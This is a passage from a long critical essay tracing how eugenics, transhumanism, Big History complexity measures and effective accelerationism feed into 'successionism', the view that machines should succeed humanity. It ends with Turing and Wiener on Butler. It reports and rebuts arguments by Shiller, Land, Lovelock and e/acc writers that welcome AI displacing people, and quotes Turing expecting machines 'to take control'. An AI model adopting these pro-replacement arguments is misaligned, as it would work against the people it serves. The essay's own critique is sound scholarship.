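Muller's plan relied on women's consent, but a small group would still have had to decide which men were outstanding. His own choices depended on his politics, since he left Lenin and Marx out of later lists.

### Eugenicists who claimed Nietzsche

The German philosopher Alexander Tille taught at the University of Glasgow and edited the first English collection of Nietzsche's works. In *Von Darwin bis Nietzsche* (1895), he argued that Darwin's followers had accepted evolution but kept a humanitarian morality that it had made obsolete. He thought Nietzsche had drawn the right conclusion, that morality should serve the improvement of the race. In 1893, Tille had described the slums of East London as a national sanatorium, on the grounds that they killed off the unfit.

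Tille could cite what Nietzsche wrote about pity and degenerate life, but Nietzsche also held that the weak usually defeat the strong. On that view, slums would not reliably kill the weak and spare the strong. Slums killed people who were poor or who had little resistance to tuberculosis, and neither is a good measure of courage or self-command.

In 1909 Maximilian Mügge presented eugenics to readers of the *Eugenics Review* as a way to the superman. Anthony Ludovici, who translated Nietzsche, called for "controlled and legalized infanticide" in a 1926 book that Harper discusses. Mügge and Ludovici both treated the superman as a goal for breeding, although Nietzsche had complained in *Ecce Homo* that readers mistook him for a Darwinist. They had read Nietzsche closely and were influenced by him, but this does not show that he would have accepted their programme.

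### Julian Huxley's new word

Riskin (2026), in *Eugenics and the Modern Synthesis, Part II*, treats Huxley as the link between genetics, eugenics and modern evolutionary theory. In his 1936 Galton Lecture, Huxley warned that humanity would gradually destroy itself unless it adopted eugenics. In 1939 he joined Muller, Haldane and other geneticists in a manifesto stating that genetic improvement first required roughly equal living conditions and an end to race prejudice. As the first head of UNESCO, he wrote in 1946 that a radical eugenic policy would be politically impossible for many years. He wanted UNESCO to have the subject studied so that "much that now is unthinkable may at least become thinkable".

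Julian Huxley used the word "transhumanism" in a lecture in 1951 and made it better known with an essay of that title in 1957. In the essay, he wrote that the human species can transcend itself "in its entirety, as humanity", and focused on exploring human nature and giving people better conditions for development. He defined transhumanism as "man remaining man, but transcending himself", which excludes a machine that took our place.

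Huxley supported eugenics for decades and continued to promote it after he began using the word "transhumanism". In 1962 he told a symposium that civilisation was "becoming dysgenic", meaning that its inherited quality was declining. He proposed making full use of genetics and developing new methods of reproduction. Globaia, in a digest of a paper on this history, says that he developed transhumanism while he was president of the British Eugenics Society, from 1959 to 1962, but he had already used the word and supported eugenics before then.

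### The argument from ancestry

Globaia summarises *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), a paper by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist. "TESCREAL" stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (Goertzel's version), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect self-improving machines to suddenly transform the world. Rationalists, in this sense, are a community that tries to improve its reasoning, and effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with limited money and time.

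The argument, as Jaiswal (2025) summarises it in *The TESCREAL Bundle* and as the two explained it in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, has five premises and a conclusion:

1. The first wave of eugenicists tried to improve the human stock over many generations by controlling who had children.
2. Some of them, notably Julian Huxley, went on to ask why humanity should stop at perfecting itself when it could transcend itself. This was the origin of transhumanism.
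3. Modern transhumanists kept the aim but rely on technologies that could change people within one generation. They form a second wave of eugenics.
4. The other six ideologies grew out of transhumanism or share members, ideas and attitudes with it, including a preoccupation with IQ.
5. These ideologies, and the billionaires who support them, drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do almost any intellectual task.
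6. So the race to build AGI belongs to the tradition of eugenics.

Gebru and Torres accept that many people who work on AGI do not hold these views. Torres later made the charge more specific in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025), which uses "digital eugenics" for the wish to leave biology behind, either by uploading human minds or by building separate AIs to replace us. In 2026 another critic wrote of the "cosmo-eugenicist attitude inherent in successionism", under which people must justify their existence by showing that nothing better could use their atoms.

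The third premise is the most doubtful because it widens the definition of eugenics from influencing who has children to improving human abilities by any means. On that definition, giving iodine to children whose diets lack it is eugenics, because it raises their intelligence. Torres says that the two waves differ mainly in their methods, but the method was what harmed Carrie Buck. Some techniques, such as choosing among embryos by their genes, count as eugenics even on the narrow definition, but a drug that slowed ageing would not.

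The fifth premise also leaves out a lot, including a 1955 proposal by computer scientists to make machines simulate every feature of intelligence, more than thirty years before the extropians organised. Gebru and Torres could reply that the aim was marginal until people in the bundle funded it. They may be right about the funding, but wealthy backers can speed up a project without having set its purpose.

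### People, reasoning and guilt

The claim that successionism descends from eugenics could mean that some of the same people supported both, that the two share a way of reasoning, or that supporters of one bear some guilt for the other.

The two movements share people. Haldane and Huxley were eugenicists who wrote about what might come after present humanity, and Tsiolkovsky and Teilhard also combined the two interests. But the name "transhumanism" alone does not show that modern transhumanists took their ideas from Huxley, because Max More gave the word its modern sense before he knew that Huxley had used it. Torres, in *TESCREAL*, a later encyclopedia-style summary, dates the movement to the early 1990s and gives it "roots" in eugenics and Russian cosmism, though "roots" can mean either influence or likeness.

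Some of the evidence for shared attitudes is more recent. Globaia lists messages from 1996 in which leading extropians ranked races by intelligence. Nick Bostrom wrote one of them and apologised for it in 2023. His 2002 paper on threats to humanity's future included "dysgenic pressures", though he added that measured IQs had been rising and that parents would soon be able to use genetic engineering. A former effective altruist reported that an organisation in the movement had tested a way of scoring people that subtracted points for an IQ of 100. These cases are evidence about the people involved, and critics can object to them without mentioning Galton.

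People who use an idea are not guilty of what its earlier proponents did. Galton also developed the statistical concept of regression, and Fisher invented methods that researchers still use to analyse experiments. A doctor who uses these methods to test a cancer drug takes no part in eugenics. A view's origin doesn't refute it either, because people can reach true conclusions for bad reasons. But its origin can be a reason to check whether it is true. If the belief that one number measures a person's worth became popular among people who wanted to rank classes and races, anyone who still holds it should have better evidence than they had.

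*Whose Safety?* (2026) uses the same ancestry to criticise AI safety research, and argues that the bundle's promise to liberate all of humanity leaves out Black and marginalised people. That charge is equally serious whatever the history of AI safety, and testing it means looking at who decides and who would benefit.

### A bundle of people who disagree

Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, grants that the label picks out assumptions that many people in Silicon Valley share, such as that minds need not be human and that AI will shape the future. But people who share assumptions can want opposite things, as Republicans and Democrats do even though both accept elections. Marc Andreessen wants AI as fast as possible, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the rationalist community, wants to halt its development because he expects it to kill everyone. Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who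 accepts one of the seven ideas as accepting all of them. In Mindplex's *Against Contractionism*, a transhumanist who rejects longtermism asks whether being a transhumanist commits him to the other six.

Torres replies that the disagreement is shallower than it looks. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* accuses two authors who want to stop the race to superintelligence of hiding their hope that a posthuman species will take over from humanity. On this view, they object to the successor AI companies are likely to produce but would welcome a different one.

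This is a fair point about anyone who holds that hope, but it does not apply to the whole bundle. Someone who donates to malaria charities because of effective altruism has no view about successors. Even the difference between wanting to stop today's AI companies and wanting to hurry them matters to everyone now alive. Many members reject succession by AI, as Torres accepts, so membership is poor evidence that someone supports it.

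### Choice and coercion

The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar defended what he called liberal eugenics in a 1998 article and a 2004 book. Earlier eugenicists wanted the state to decide what kind of people there should be, whereas Agar wanted it to stay neutral and let parents choose genetic enhancements for their children according to their own idea of a good life. But he would not let parents choose traits that would narrow their children's freedom to live differently.

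Torres thinks such a programme would be illiberal in practice. Choices can put pressure on other people. If most parents in a town paid for cleverer children, the rest might feel they had to do the same. Parents in several countries have produced a large surplus of boys without any law requiring them to prefer sons. This is a reason for rules, but a mother who wants a healthy child is not equivalent to a court that orders an operation.

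Agar's defence does not extend to succession by AI, because a couple who choose enhancement leave their neighbours free to refuse, while a laboratory that builds a successor to humanity decides for everybody. In *Humanity's End* (2010), Agar opposed even enhancement extreme enough to produce posthumans, partly because they might feel entitled to sacrifice ordinary people. So someone can accept a form of eugenics, and call it eugenics, but still reject succession.

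### Ranking and replacing

The eugenic reasoning that matters most for successionism goes as follows:

1. We can rank beings by worth on a single scale.
2. Some beings rank below others.
3. Those lower down use space and resources that higher beings could use better.
4. It would therefore be good for the higher to replace the lower.

Bond reasoned this way in 1928, when he said that people "ought to welcome the extinction of the degenerate race". In 1920, two German professors, the jurist Karl Binding and the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche, had written of "life unworthy of life" and calculated the cost of caring for patients in institutions. The men who organised the killing of such patients from 1939 drew on the same argument.

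The philosopher Derek Shiller makes a similar argument about humanity. In a passage quoted by Truthdig, he argues that we may soon be able to make artificial creatures with whatever traits we like, and that we should "engineer our extinction" so that the planet's resources can go to creatures with better lives. Torres reports that Yudkowsky, who opposes the current AI race, has wondered whether people might be "too sad in some ways" to keep around, and that he compared having biological humans in a posthuman world to choosing to have a disabled child.

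Shiller's scale is much better than Bond's because it measures how good a life is for whoever lives it, whereas Bond ranked people by their supposed value to the race. Shiller's conclusion also doesn't require killing, since a species would die out if everyone stopped having children. But he still argues that machine successors should take our place because their lives would be better. This values people only for the well-being in their lives, so it allows them to be replaced by beings who would have more.

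Philosophers call a being replaceable if its death or absence is no loss so long as an equally good life takes its place. Peter Singer, the best-known defender of this idea, applied it to animals that have no sense of their own future and, more controversially, to newborn babies, but not to beings who want to go on living. Almost everyone at risk from a machine takeover wants to live. A successionist who ranks AIs above people must therefore explain why the wishes of those ranked lower no longer protect them, and eugenicists never had a good answer to that question.

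Not every successionist ranks beings in this way. Page was objecting to a ranking when he called Musk a specieist, and people who want to include machines often compare their cause with earlier struggles against racism and sexism. The comparison supports giving conscious machines some moral standing, but not replacing humans with them, because those struggles included more people without removing those already included.

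The 2026 critic who used the term "cosmo-eugenicist" proposed that people may go on living, having children and holding power even if someone has proved that something else would be better. This seems right for life and children, but slave owners could have defended their power the same way, and people who rule others owe them a justification. Such a proof therefore has no bearing on who may exist, but it might conceivably have some bearing on who should govern, for example if it showed that an AI judged cases more fairly than any court.

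### Where succession by machines differs

Most eugenicists wanted to save humanity from extinction or decline, whereas successionists accept human extinction, the outcome eugenicists most feared. The physician Caleb Saleeby announced in 1909 that eugenics would "save the world", and Harper traces much present-day worry about human extinction to eugenicists like him. They ranked groups within the species and wanted those they considered better to inherit the Earth.

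Eugenic laws also targeted people whom the lawmakers already despised, whereas a machine successor would displace even its own engineers and their children. That would avoid the injustice of singling out the weak, but it would harm far more people. It also might not displace everyone at once, and those with the least money and power would probably be displaced first.

Building an AI does not require control over anyone's births, but Torres quotes Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, as saying that he has met AI workers who think it unethical to have human babies because parents become attached to the biological world. Lanier is describing private conversations and does not say how many people he means. If his account is accurate, these workers have adopted negative eugenics for the whole species, though so far they have only advised people against having children.

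The eugenicists were also wrong about the facts. Feeble-mindedness was not a single inherited condition, and Carrie Buck's daughter Vivian was a good pupil. The claim that machines think better than we do, by contrast, could be true, and for many tasks it already is. But sterilising Carrie Buck would have wronged her even if the state's witnesses had been right about her intelligence.

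## Rising complexity from Big History to effective accelerationism

Galton's standard of the good specimen only compares members of the same kind, but physical quantities can be used to compare anything. A star, a frog and a laptop all have mass and use energy, so a physicist can place them in one series. If the values are higher for things that appeared more recently, the series looks like progress, and machines fit into it as easily as animals do. In recent decades, several writers have described progress this way, starting with the Big Bang instead of the first cell.

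### Eight thresholds

Big History combines cosmic, biological and human history into one story, usually of rising complexity. The historian David Christian gave its best-known version in a 2011 TED talk. He named eight thresholds: the Big Bang, the first stars, new chemical elements, the Earth and solar system, life, our species, agriculture and the modern revolution. Bill Gates, who had listened to Christian's recorded lectures, helped him turn them into a course for secondary schools.

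The second law of thermodynamics makes this history puzzling but does not rule it out. Total entropy, or disorder, tends to grow, but order can increase in one place if disorder increases by more elsewhere. In *The Ninth Threshold*, Christian explains that new things appear where the right ingredients meet the right conditions. He does not describe a force that pushes the universe towards complexity. His candidate for the next threshold is a "conscious planet", where billions of people make deliberate decisions that shape the Earth's future. He expects this to turn out well for our children and does not mention machine successors.

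Fred Spier, another founder of the field, wants to abandon the thresholds. In *Thresholds of Increasing Complexity in Big History*, Spier (2022) complains that nobody has stated what counts as one. The list of thresholds omits photosynthesis, complex cells and the use of fire. It begins with the whole universe, then narrows to one planet and then to one species, and three of its eight thresholds fall in a period that Spier puts at 0.05% of cosmic history. It also leaves out decline, such as the loss of wild species over the past 12,000 years. Defenders told Spier that the choice is arbitrary but works well in teaching. OER Project's *An Introduction to Big History* offers pupils a second scheme, with four movements instead of eight thresholds.

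That is a good enough defence of a school course, but it makes the list no basis for a forecast. If a historian picks steps because they led to us, the list will naturally seem to lead to us. A successionist could add AI as the ninth step as easily as Christian adds a conscious planet.

### Chaisson's number

Eric Chaisson, an astrophysicist at Harvard, wanted to measure the rise in complexity. Chaisson (2011), in *Energy Rate Density as a Complexity Metric and Evolutionary Driver*, used the power flowing through a system divided by the system's mass:

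Φ = *P*/*m*.

The idea seems reasonable at first sight. Complicated structures tend to fall apart without a steady supply of energy, and dividing by mass keeps galaxies from ranking highest just because they are big.

The Sun gives off about 4 × 10³³ ergs a second (an erg is a ten-millionth of a joule) and has a mass of about 2 × 10³³ grams, so its energy rate density is 2 erg/s/g. A 70-kilogram person who lies still and fasts uses about 1,680 kilocalories a day, or 81 watts. That is 8.1 × 10⁸ ergs a second for 70,000 grams, or about 12,000 erg/s/g. Gram for gram, a resting person uses energy some six thousand times as fast as the Sun. In ordinary daily life the figure is nearer 20,000, according to Chaisson (2011), in *Energy Rate Density. II. Probing Further a New Complexity Metric*. Some of his other averages are:

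| System | Energy rate density (erg/s/g) |
|---|---|
| Milky Way | 0.5 |
| Sun | 2 |
| Plants | 900 |
| Mammals | 40,000 |
| Human brain | 150,000 |
| Laptop computer | 280,000 |
| Human society | 500,000 |
| Car in use | 1,000,000 |
| Jet airliner | 27,000,000 |

Big historians took up the idea early. In an article excerpted in P2P Foundation's *Emergence of a General Theory of Big History*, Spier recalls that Chaisson lectured to his Amsterdam course in 2000 and that Christian used part of the approach in *Maps of Time* (2004). In *Complexity in Big History* (2011), Spier also adopted energy flows, but stressed that complexity needs them to stay within favourable limits.

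### A chip, a candle and a parked car

The measure gives strange results when applied to individual cases instead of averages. A star ten times as massive as the Sun reaches 4,000 erg/s/g while burning oxygen, shortly before it explodes. That is the same as a frog's rate and higher than the average plant's. Solis (2023), in *Reexamining “Free Energy Rate Density” as a Complexity Metric*, points out that a common soil bacterium can reach 10 million, about a hundred times the figure for a person riding a bicycle. Chaisson had explained such bacteria by their long dormant periods, but Solis replies that *E. coli*, which doesn't form spores, still reaches a million.

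In his 2001 book *Cosmic Evolution*, Chaisson gave a Pentium II chip a value of about 10¹¹, more than half a million times that of a human brain, and concluded that the chip was more complex, though not more sentient. But the chip scores so high because engineers run a lot of current through very little silicon. By 2011 Chaisson considered it "probably futile" to calculate values for single chips, since a chip does nothing by itself. The same is true of a brain, but he continued to calculate values for brains.

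A candle flame scores higher still. People who measured candles at home for NPL's *Report on ‘Candle power’* (2021) got between 15 and 86 watts, and Europhysics News (2011) gives about 100 watts. If a flame produces 50 watts (5 × 10⁸ ergs a second) and contains two cubic centimetres of gas, which weigh roughly half a milligram at that temperature, its energy rate density is about 10¹² erg/s/g. That is ten times the chip's and several million times the brain's. Chaisson might object that the flame is only part of a system, but a whole 50-gram candle still reaches 10 million erg/s/g, well above human civilisation.

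Chaisson could also deny that a candle is a complex system, but then he would need some other way to recognise complexity. Solis's main criticism is that Chaisson never checks his number against an independent measure, so when it conflicts with common sense, there is no way to tell which is wrong.

The figure for society depends heavily on which mass we count. Chaisson divides all the energy people use by the mass of their bodies, although most of that energy flows through furnaces, engines and power stations. In 2020, researchers at the Weizmann Institute estimated that everything people have built weighs about 1.1 trillion tonnes. If we divide by that mass instead, the figure for society is about 170, well below that for a plant.

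The measure may still be useful for comparing, say, successive generations of aircraft, but it measures how intensively something uses energy rather than how complex it is. A parked car scores zero even though it has all the parts of a moving one. Halving the power a computer needs to do the same work halves its score. The average American scores four times the world average, partly because Americans heat and cool large houses. Chaisson (2022), in *Energy Budgets of Evolving Nations and Their Growing Cities*, nevertheless offers the measure as a guide to whether societies are winning or losing.

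Chaisson draws more cautious conclusions than some of his readers do. Chaisson (2015), in *Energy Flows in Low-entropy Complex Systems*, finds no "purpose, plan or design" in his data. Chaisson (2012), in *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, does predict that something else will "supplant humanity" as the most complex thing we know of. He finds it entirely reasonable that people might merge with machines or give way to them, but adds that we might simply learn to live with them. He does not urge anyone to help whatever might supplant us.

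### Kurzweil's epochs and Lovelock's gardeners

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil told the same history in terms of information. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he divided it into six epochs. In the first four, information is stored in the structure of atoms, then in DNA, then in patterns of nerve cells in brains, and then in hardware and software. In the fifth, people merge with their technology, and in the sixth, their intelligence spreads through the universe, which "wakes up". Each epoch builds on the one before and arrives faster.

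Chaisson complained that information is much harder to measure than energy, and thought the coming change would matter no more than many earlier ones. The acceleration may also be partly an illusion, because we know far more about recent events than remote ones. A list of milestones made in any period will therefore tend to cluster near that period.

*Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) compares Kurzweil and Moravec with Jewish and Christian writers who expected a glorious new world to replace a corrupt one. Kurzweil's waking universe also resembles Teilhard's Omega Point. Kurzweil accepts the claims about machinery, ranking and welcome, but he would deny that anybody replaces us, because he regards the merged beings as human. That reply works for people who merge, but anyone who declined would share the world with a different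 and much more powerful kind of being.

James Lovelock, the British scientist who proposed that living things help keep the Earth habitable, published *Novacene* in 2019, the year he turned 100. He predicted that AI systems would begin to design and build their own successors, which he called cyborgs, though they would contain no flesh. They might think ten thousand times as fast as we do, so they would see us roughly as we see plants. Lovelock thought we should not be afraid, since our role had been to bring them into existence and they would go on to understand the cosmos better than we can.

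Lovelock therefore held all four claims, but he expected control succession rather than extinction. He reasoned that electronic beings would also need a cool planet and would keep organic life going because it helps to regulate the temperature. This gives them a stronger reason to preserve algae and forests than to preserve people, who have lately been warming the planet. They might value organic life as a whole and still remove humans.

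### A proposed law of functional information

In 2023 the astrobiologist Michael Wong, the mineralogist Robert Hazen and seven colleagues proposed a new law of nature in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*. They use functional information, which measures how rare it is for an arrangement of parts to do a given job at least as well as some chosen standard. If a fraction *F* of all possible arrangements does so, then the functional information in bits is

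*I* = −log₂ *F*.

A four-digit lock has 10,000 possible settings. If only one opens it, *F* is 1/10,000 and the functional information is about 13.3 bits. If a hundred settings open it, it falls to 6.6 bits.

According to the proposed law, functional information will increase in any system where many different arrangements form and undergo selection for some function. For minerals, that function may simply be lasting a long time, while living things also have to keep processes going and produce new ones.

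Part of this is true by definition. The arrangements that do a job very well can never outnumber those that do it at least fairly well. So if selection improves performance, *F* cannot rise and functional information cannot fall. The interesting claim is that minerals, stars and organisms all satisfy the condition, and that selection keeps raising performance. The biologist Meredith Root-Bernstein objected in 2024 that evolution is not driven towards greater information and complexity. Functional information is very hard to calculate outside simple cases. Nobody can count the possible arrangements of the molecules in a cell, and the same arrangement has different values for different functions.

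Hazen and Wong tested the law in 2024 by dividing the history of Earth's minerals into nine stages and estimating what fraction of the possible chemical formulas occurred in each. The fraction shrank at every stage, so functional information rose as predicted. This supports the law only modestly, because later stages involve more elements and longer formulas. These greatly increase the number of possible formulas, so the fraction was almost certain to shrink. Hazen and Wong also found that mineral functional information may be approaching a maximum.

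The proposal does not support successionism, because a function can be good, bad or indifferent. A virus that evades every vaccine, for example, has a great deal of functional information.

### What England proved

The physicist Jeremy England, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *Statistical physics of self-replication* in 2013. He compared how often a thing makes a copy of itself with how often the process runs backwards and a copy falls apart into its ingredients. Call the two rates *g* and *δ*. England showed that each act of copying must raise the total entropy of the thing and its surroundings by at least

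Δ*S* ≥ ln(*g*/*δ*),

measured in units of Boltzmann's constant.

One of his examples was RNA, a relative of DNA. If a strand copies itself in about an hour and one of its links breaks after about four years, the ratio of the rates is about 35,000. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 10.5, so each copying must produce at least 10.5 units of entropy. Something that copied itself equally fast but lasted longer would have to produce more, because the more rarely a process reverses, the more entropy it has to generate.

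The inequality sets a minimum on the entropy that copying must produce. It does not imply that a thing which produces more entropy will copy itself faster. A bonfire, for example, produces entropy quickly but doesn't make another bonfire unless there is more wood nearby. England's result also does not imply that matter will start copying itself or become intelligent.

England went further in 2015 with an idea he called dissipative adaptation. If an outside source of energy, such as light or shaking, keeps driving a group of particles, they sometimes absorb enough energy to get over a barrier into a new arrangement. If they then give off that energy as heat, they cannot easily go back. Over time they may collect in arrangements that took a lot of energy to reach. But this depends on the barriers and the kind of driving, and particles in such arrangements need not keep absorbing a lot of energy.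 In 2021 England and others reported that swarms of small flapping robots adapted by settling into patterns in which their own movements jostled them less.

### The founding notes of effective accelerationism

Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, built a political programme on this physics. Both names are pseudonyms. In December 2023 the magazine Forbes identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* are a list of short points, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

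1. Matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more free energy (energy available for work) and turns more of it into entropy.
2. Life spreads because more living things do this faster, and evolution is a special case of the same tendency.
3. Intelligence is a quicker form of it, which helps living things to find resources.
4. Companies and states are larger organisms, and capitalism is an intelligence that directs resources to the useful ones.
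5. Free competition among many varied experiments adapts better than central control.
6. Intelligence will have to move into non-biological bodies, because most free energy lies beyond the Earth.
7. We should follow the "will of the universe" and speed the process up.

They conclude that people should develop AI quickly and resist attempts to slow it down. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* likewise describes the movement as centred on the idea that a simple principle of thermodynamics favours ever more complex and intelligent life.

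### From sunlight to markets

Beff Jezos and bayeslord start from the claim that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has adapted to capture more energy. England's work does not establish this, because he used exponentials to compare particular processes with their reversals, not to rank whole futures.

Life is also not especially important for producing entropy on Earth, since bare rock turns sunlight into waste heat too. By Chaisson's figures, sunlight reaches the ground at a rate of about 90,000 terawatts, and human society uses about 19.

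Natural selection doesn't reliably favour heavy users of energy either. Chaisson notes that small desert mammals have lower metabolic rates than other mammals of their size because food is scarce. Intelligence can help an animal find food, but brains use a lot of energy. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses 20–25% of its energy. For many animals, the benefits of a bigger brain would not outweigh the extra energy it needs.

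The comparison of capitalism with intelligence is more useful. Beff Jezos and bayeslord are right that prices bring together information no single planner has, and that a regulator working from a simple model of a complicated economy can do a lot of damage. But a market responds to buyers in proportion to what they can spend, and its prices leave out harms that nobody has to pay for, so calling it intelligent does not show that it produces what people want.

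They defend free competition with Fisher's theorem, which links the growth of average fitness to the variance in fitness. Suppose half of a population leave one offspring each, the other half leave three each, and offspring inherit their parents' fertility. The average is two. Three-quarters of the next generation come from the more fertile half, so the average rises to 2.5. The increase of 0.5 equals the variance (1) divided by the old average (2). If everyone had left two offspring, the variance would have been zero and the average would not have risen.

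This is a good reason to let people try different things, provided that the failures are small and others can learn from them. But Fisher's theorem applies only if there is a next generation, and an AI experiment that killed everyone would leave no survivors to copy the more cautious laboratories. Fitness in the theorem also means leaving copies, so a highly addictive app could have high fitness.

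A footnote credits Nick Land with emphasising that capitalism is a form of intelligence. Land, a British philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, is the main source of accelerationism. His essay *Meltdown* (1994) describes the Earth as captured by a "technocapital singularity", the same phrase that Beff Jezos and bayeslord use for the limit they want to reach. Land wrote that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future" and offered no consolation for it, whereas his successors present the same process as good news.

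### Why minds should leave biology

Beff Jezos and bayeslord write that their movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". They argue that if our ancestors had all feared evolutionary forks, we would not exist. That is true, but our ancestors did not choose to produce us. Being glad that we exist doesn't oblige us to make something that might displace us, any more than being grateful that our parents had us obliges us to have children.

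They may be right that machines will travel between the stars more easily than people, since a probe needs no food and can wait for centuries. But people could send probes and stay at home, so the difficulty of reaching other stars is no reason for anyone to give up this planet.

They also dismiss the possibility of highly intelligent machines that feel nothing, arguing that such machines would be at an evolutionary disadvantage. George Eliot's narrator had supposed instead that machines would work better without consciousness. Neither offers any evidence. But the question matters more for the accelerationists, because they want to carry "the light of consciousness" to the stars, and if they are wrong, the machines will not carry it.

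The founding text of effective accelerationism does not say that its supporters want humanity to disappear. In *based beff jezos and the accelerationists*, a commenter reports Verdon's view that AI will not kill everyone, because a world with less consciousness would have lower value. But an outcome being bad doesn't prevent it. The commenter adds that the real disagreement is about whether markets keep AI aligned with what people want.

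Markets will serve people for as long as people have money to spend and control over what they buy. The United States had more than twenty million horses and mules around 1915 and about three million by 1960. The transport market had worked very well for the people who bought tractors and cars, but not for the animals those machines replaced.

### Whether the universe needs help

Even if all the physics were right, the duty to accelerate would not follow. One reader of the founding text imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because he believes the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. Everything he says about nitrogen could be correct, and it still wouldn't justify refusing to treat her.

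Another problem for accelerationism is that if the growth of intelligence is a law of nature, it will happen without our help. But if people can stop it, the future depends partly on what they choose, and the tendency alone gives them no reason to choose growth.

An accelerationist could answer that human effort is how the tendency works, just as a heartbeat is how blood circulates. But people who campaign for a pause in AI development are also matter through which energy flows, so if the tendency works through Verdon, it works through his opponents too. We therefore can't use physics to decide which side to join.

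Beff Jezos and bayeslord value turning free energy into "utility", not just into entropy. If they valued entropy alone, they would have a reason to favor nuclear war, which would quickly turn a lot of free energy into entropy. But utility has to be useful to someone. Once they say who that is, they have an ordinary argument about whom AI will benefit, which no longer depends on thermodynamics.

Verdon has since put more weight on growth. On Lex Fridman's podcast in December 2023, he recommended measuring progress by the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they can use, from a planet's supply to a star's and then a galaxy's. The scale does not divide by mass, so it avoids Chaisson's problem of deciding what to weigh. But it also counts wasted energy, so a civilisation would move up the scale by leaving its lights on all day.

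The movement's best replies concern what happens to people and do not depend on physics. Beff Jezos and bayeslord warn that a civilisation that tries to stay exactly as it is will probably fail, and that people who acquire the power to control AI may abuse it. Both dangers are real. New medicines and cheaper energy also save lives, so delaying them leads to deaths. These are good reasons to consider the harms of caution, but they don't settle how fast to go.

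### Andreessen's version and the movement in 2026

Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (October 2023) relies almost entirely on reasons of this kind. He takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land and lists Beff Jezos and bayeslord among his patron saints, but he insists that "all the machines work for us." He promises abundance, longer lives and a larger human population, and claims that people will die if AI is slowed down.

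Andreessen therefore rejects the replacement claim while praising people who are at least relaxed about it. His version is easier to defend because it makes human benefit the test. It also gives him a reason, which he doesn't discuss, to slow down whenever a machine stops benefiting us.

By 2026 the movement had money and influential supporters. Verdon's company, Extropic, designs computer hardware that uses the random motion of electrons, and had raised $14.1 million by the time *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* appeared. That essay supports the movement but expresses doubt that present physics can explain how life and consciousness arise. Vox reports that Garry Tan, head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Extropic, as did Balaji Srinivasan, who wants entrepreneurs to found new states. Verdon now calls the movement a "meta-religion"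 about faith in the universe's drive towards intelligence.

Vox also argues that technologists with such views have won over the Trump administration and cleared the way for acceleration. The administration has favoured faster AI development, but officials can want that for profit or to stay ahead of China, without holding any view about entropy. Similarly, people who put "e/acc" in their profiles may only dislike regulation, and Sam Altman was boasting about speed when he told Verdon online that "you cannot outaccelerate me".

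## Which of these thinkers AI researchers actually read

The founders of effective accelerationism credited Nick Land in a footnote, but few AI researchers have acknowledged their influences so clearly. An explicit citation, such as Max More's quotations from Nietzsche, is the best evidence of influence because it shows that a writer knew the earlier work, though people also cite books for show. Testimony, such as Clarke's praise of *Last and First Men*, can be nearly as good, but memories are unreliable. Personal contact shows only that an idea could have passed between two people, not in which direction. Likeness alone, such as that between Hugo de Garis and Tsiolkovsky, is the weakest evidence.

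### Turing and Wiener on Butler

Alan Turing's "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), which asks whether machines can think, lists the three machine chapters of Butler's *Erewhon* in its bibliography, with the date 1865 instead of 1872. The paper comes closest to Butler in its last part, where Turing proposes to build a simple "child machine" and educate it. He compares changes to the machine with mutations and the experimenter's judgement with natural selection. Butler had also put human choice in the place of natural selection, but Turing doesn't mention him there, and any reader of Darwin could have made the comparison.

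Turing named Butler in a talk of about 1951, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory". *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) quotes it at length. Turing argued that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that we should "expect the machines to take control", as in *Erewhon*. He used Butler only for an ending that his listeners would recognise. The argument in *Erewhon* rests on people's growing dependence on machinery, which Turing leaves out.

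Turing's mother remembered that he was particularly fond of Butler's *Erewhon* in his late teens, and wrote that it "possibly set him to think" about building an intelligent machine. She published this five years after his death and was only guessing at the book's effect. In a 1948 report, Turing discussed people's reluctance to admit that mankind might have intellectual rivals. He didn't name Butler, but Gonçalves takes the idea to be Butler's. Later that summer Turing met Nicholas Furbank, who published a study of Butler the same year and became one of Turing's closest friends. Gonçalves finds the idea in Turing's work from 1947 onwards, so Turing didn't get it from Furbank, but Furbank may have reminded him where he had once read something like it.

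Gonçalves also compares Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a written conversation, with Butler's remark that a sufficiently elaborate clockwork mouse would fool us. The comparison shows only that the two ideas are similar.

Turing did not need a special reason to know Butler, because other writers were still discussing him. George Orwell talked about Butler's novel *Erewhon* in a BBC broadcast for schools in 1945. In *The Mechanical Bride* (1951), the Canadian critic Marshall McLuhan used the novel to argue that people who tend machines become as rigid as the machines.

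Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), treated Butler as a prophet. In *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, an extract from his book *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) wrote that automatic factories would turn Butler's "metaphorical dominance of the machines" into an immediate and literal problem. But the problem he described was unemployment. Machines would compete with workers as slaves do, leaving the average person with nothing to sell that anyone wanted to buy. Wiener took this warning to American union leaders, who listened sympathetically but were not equipped to act on it.

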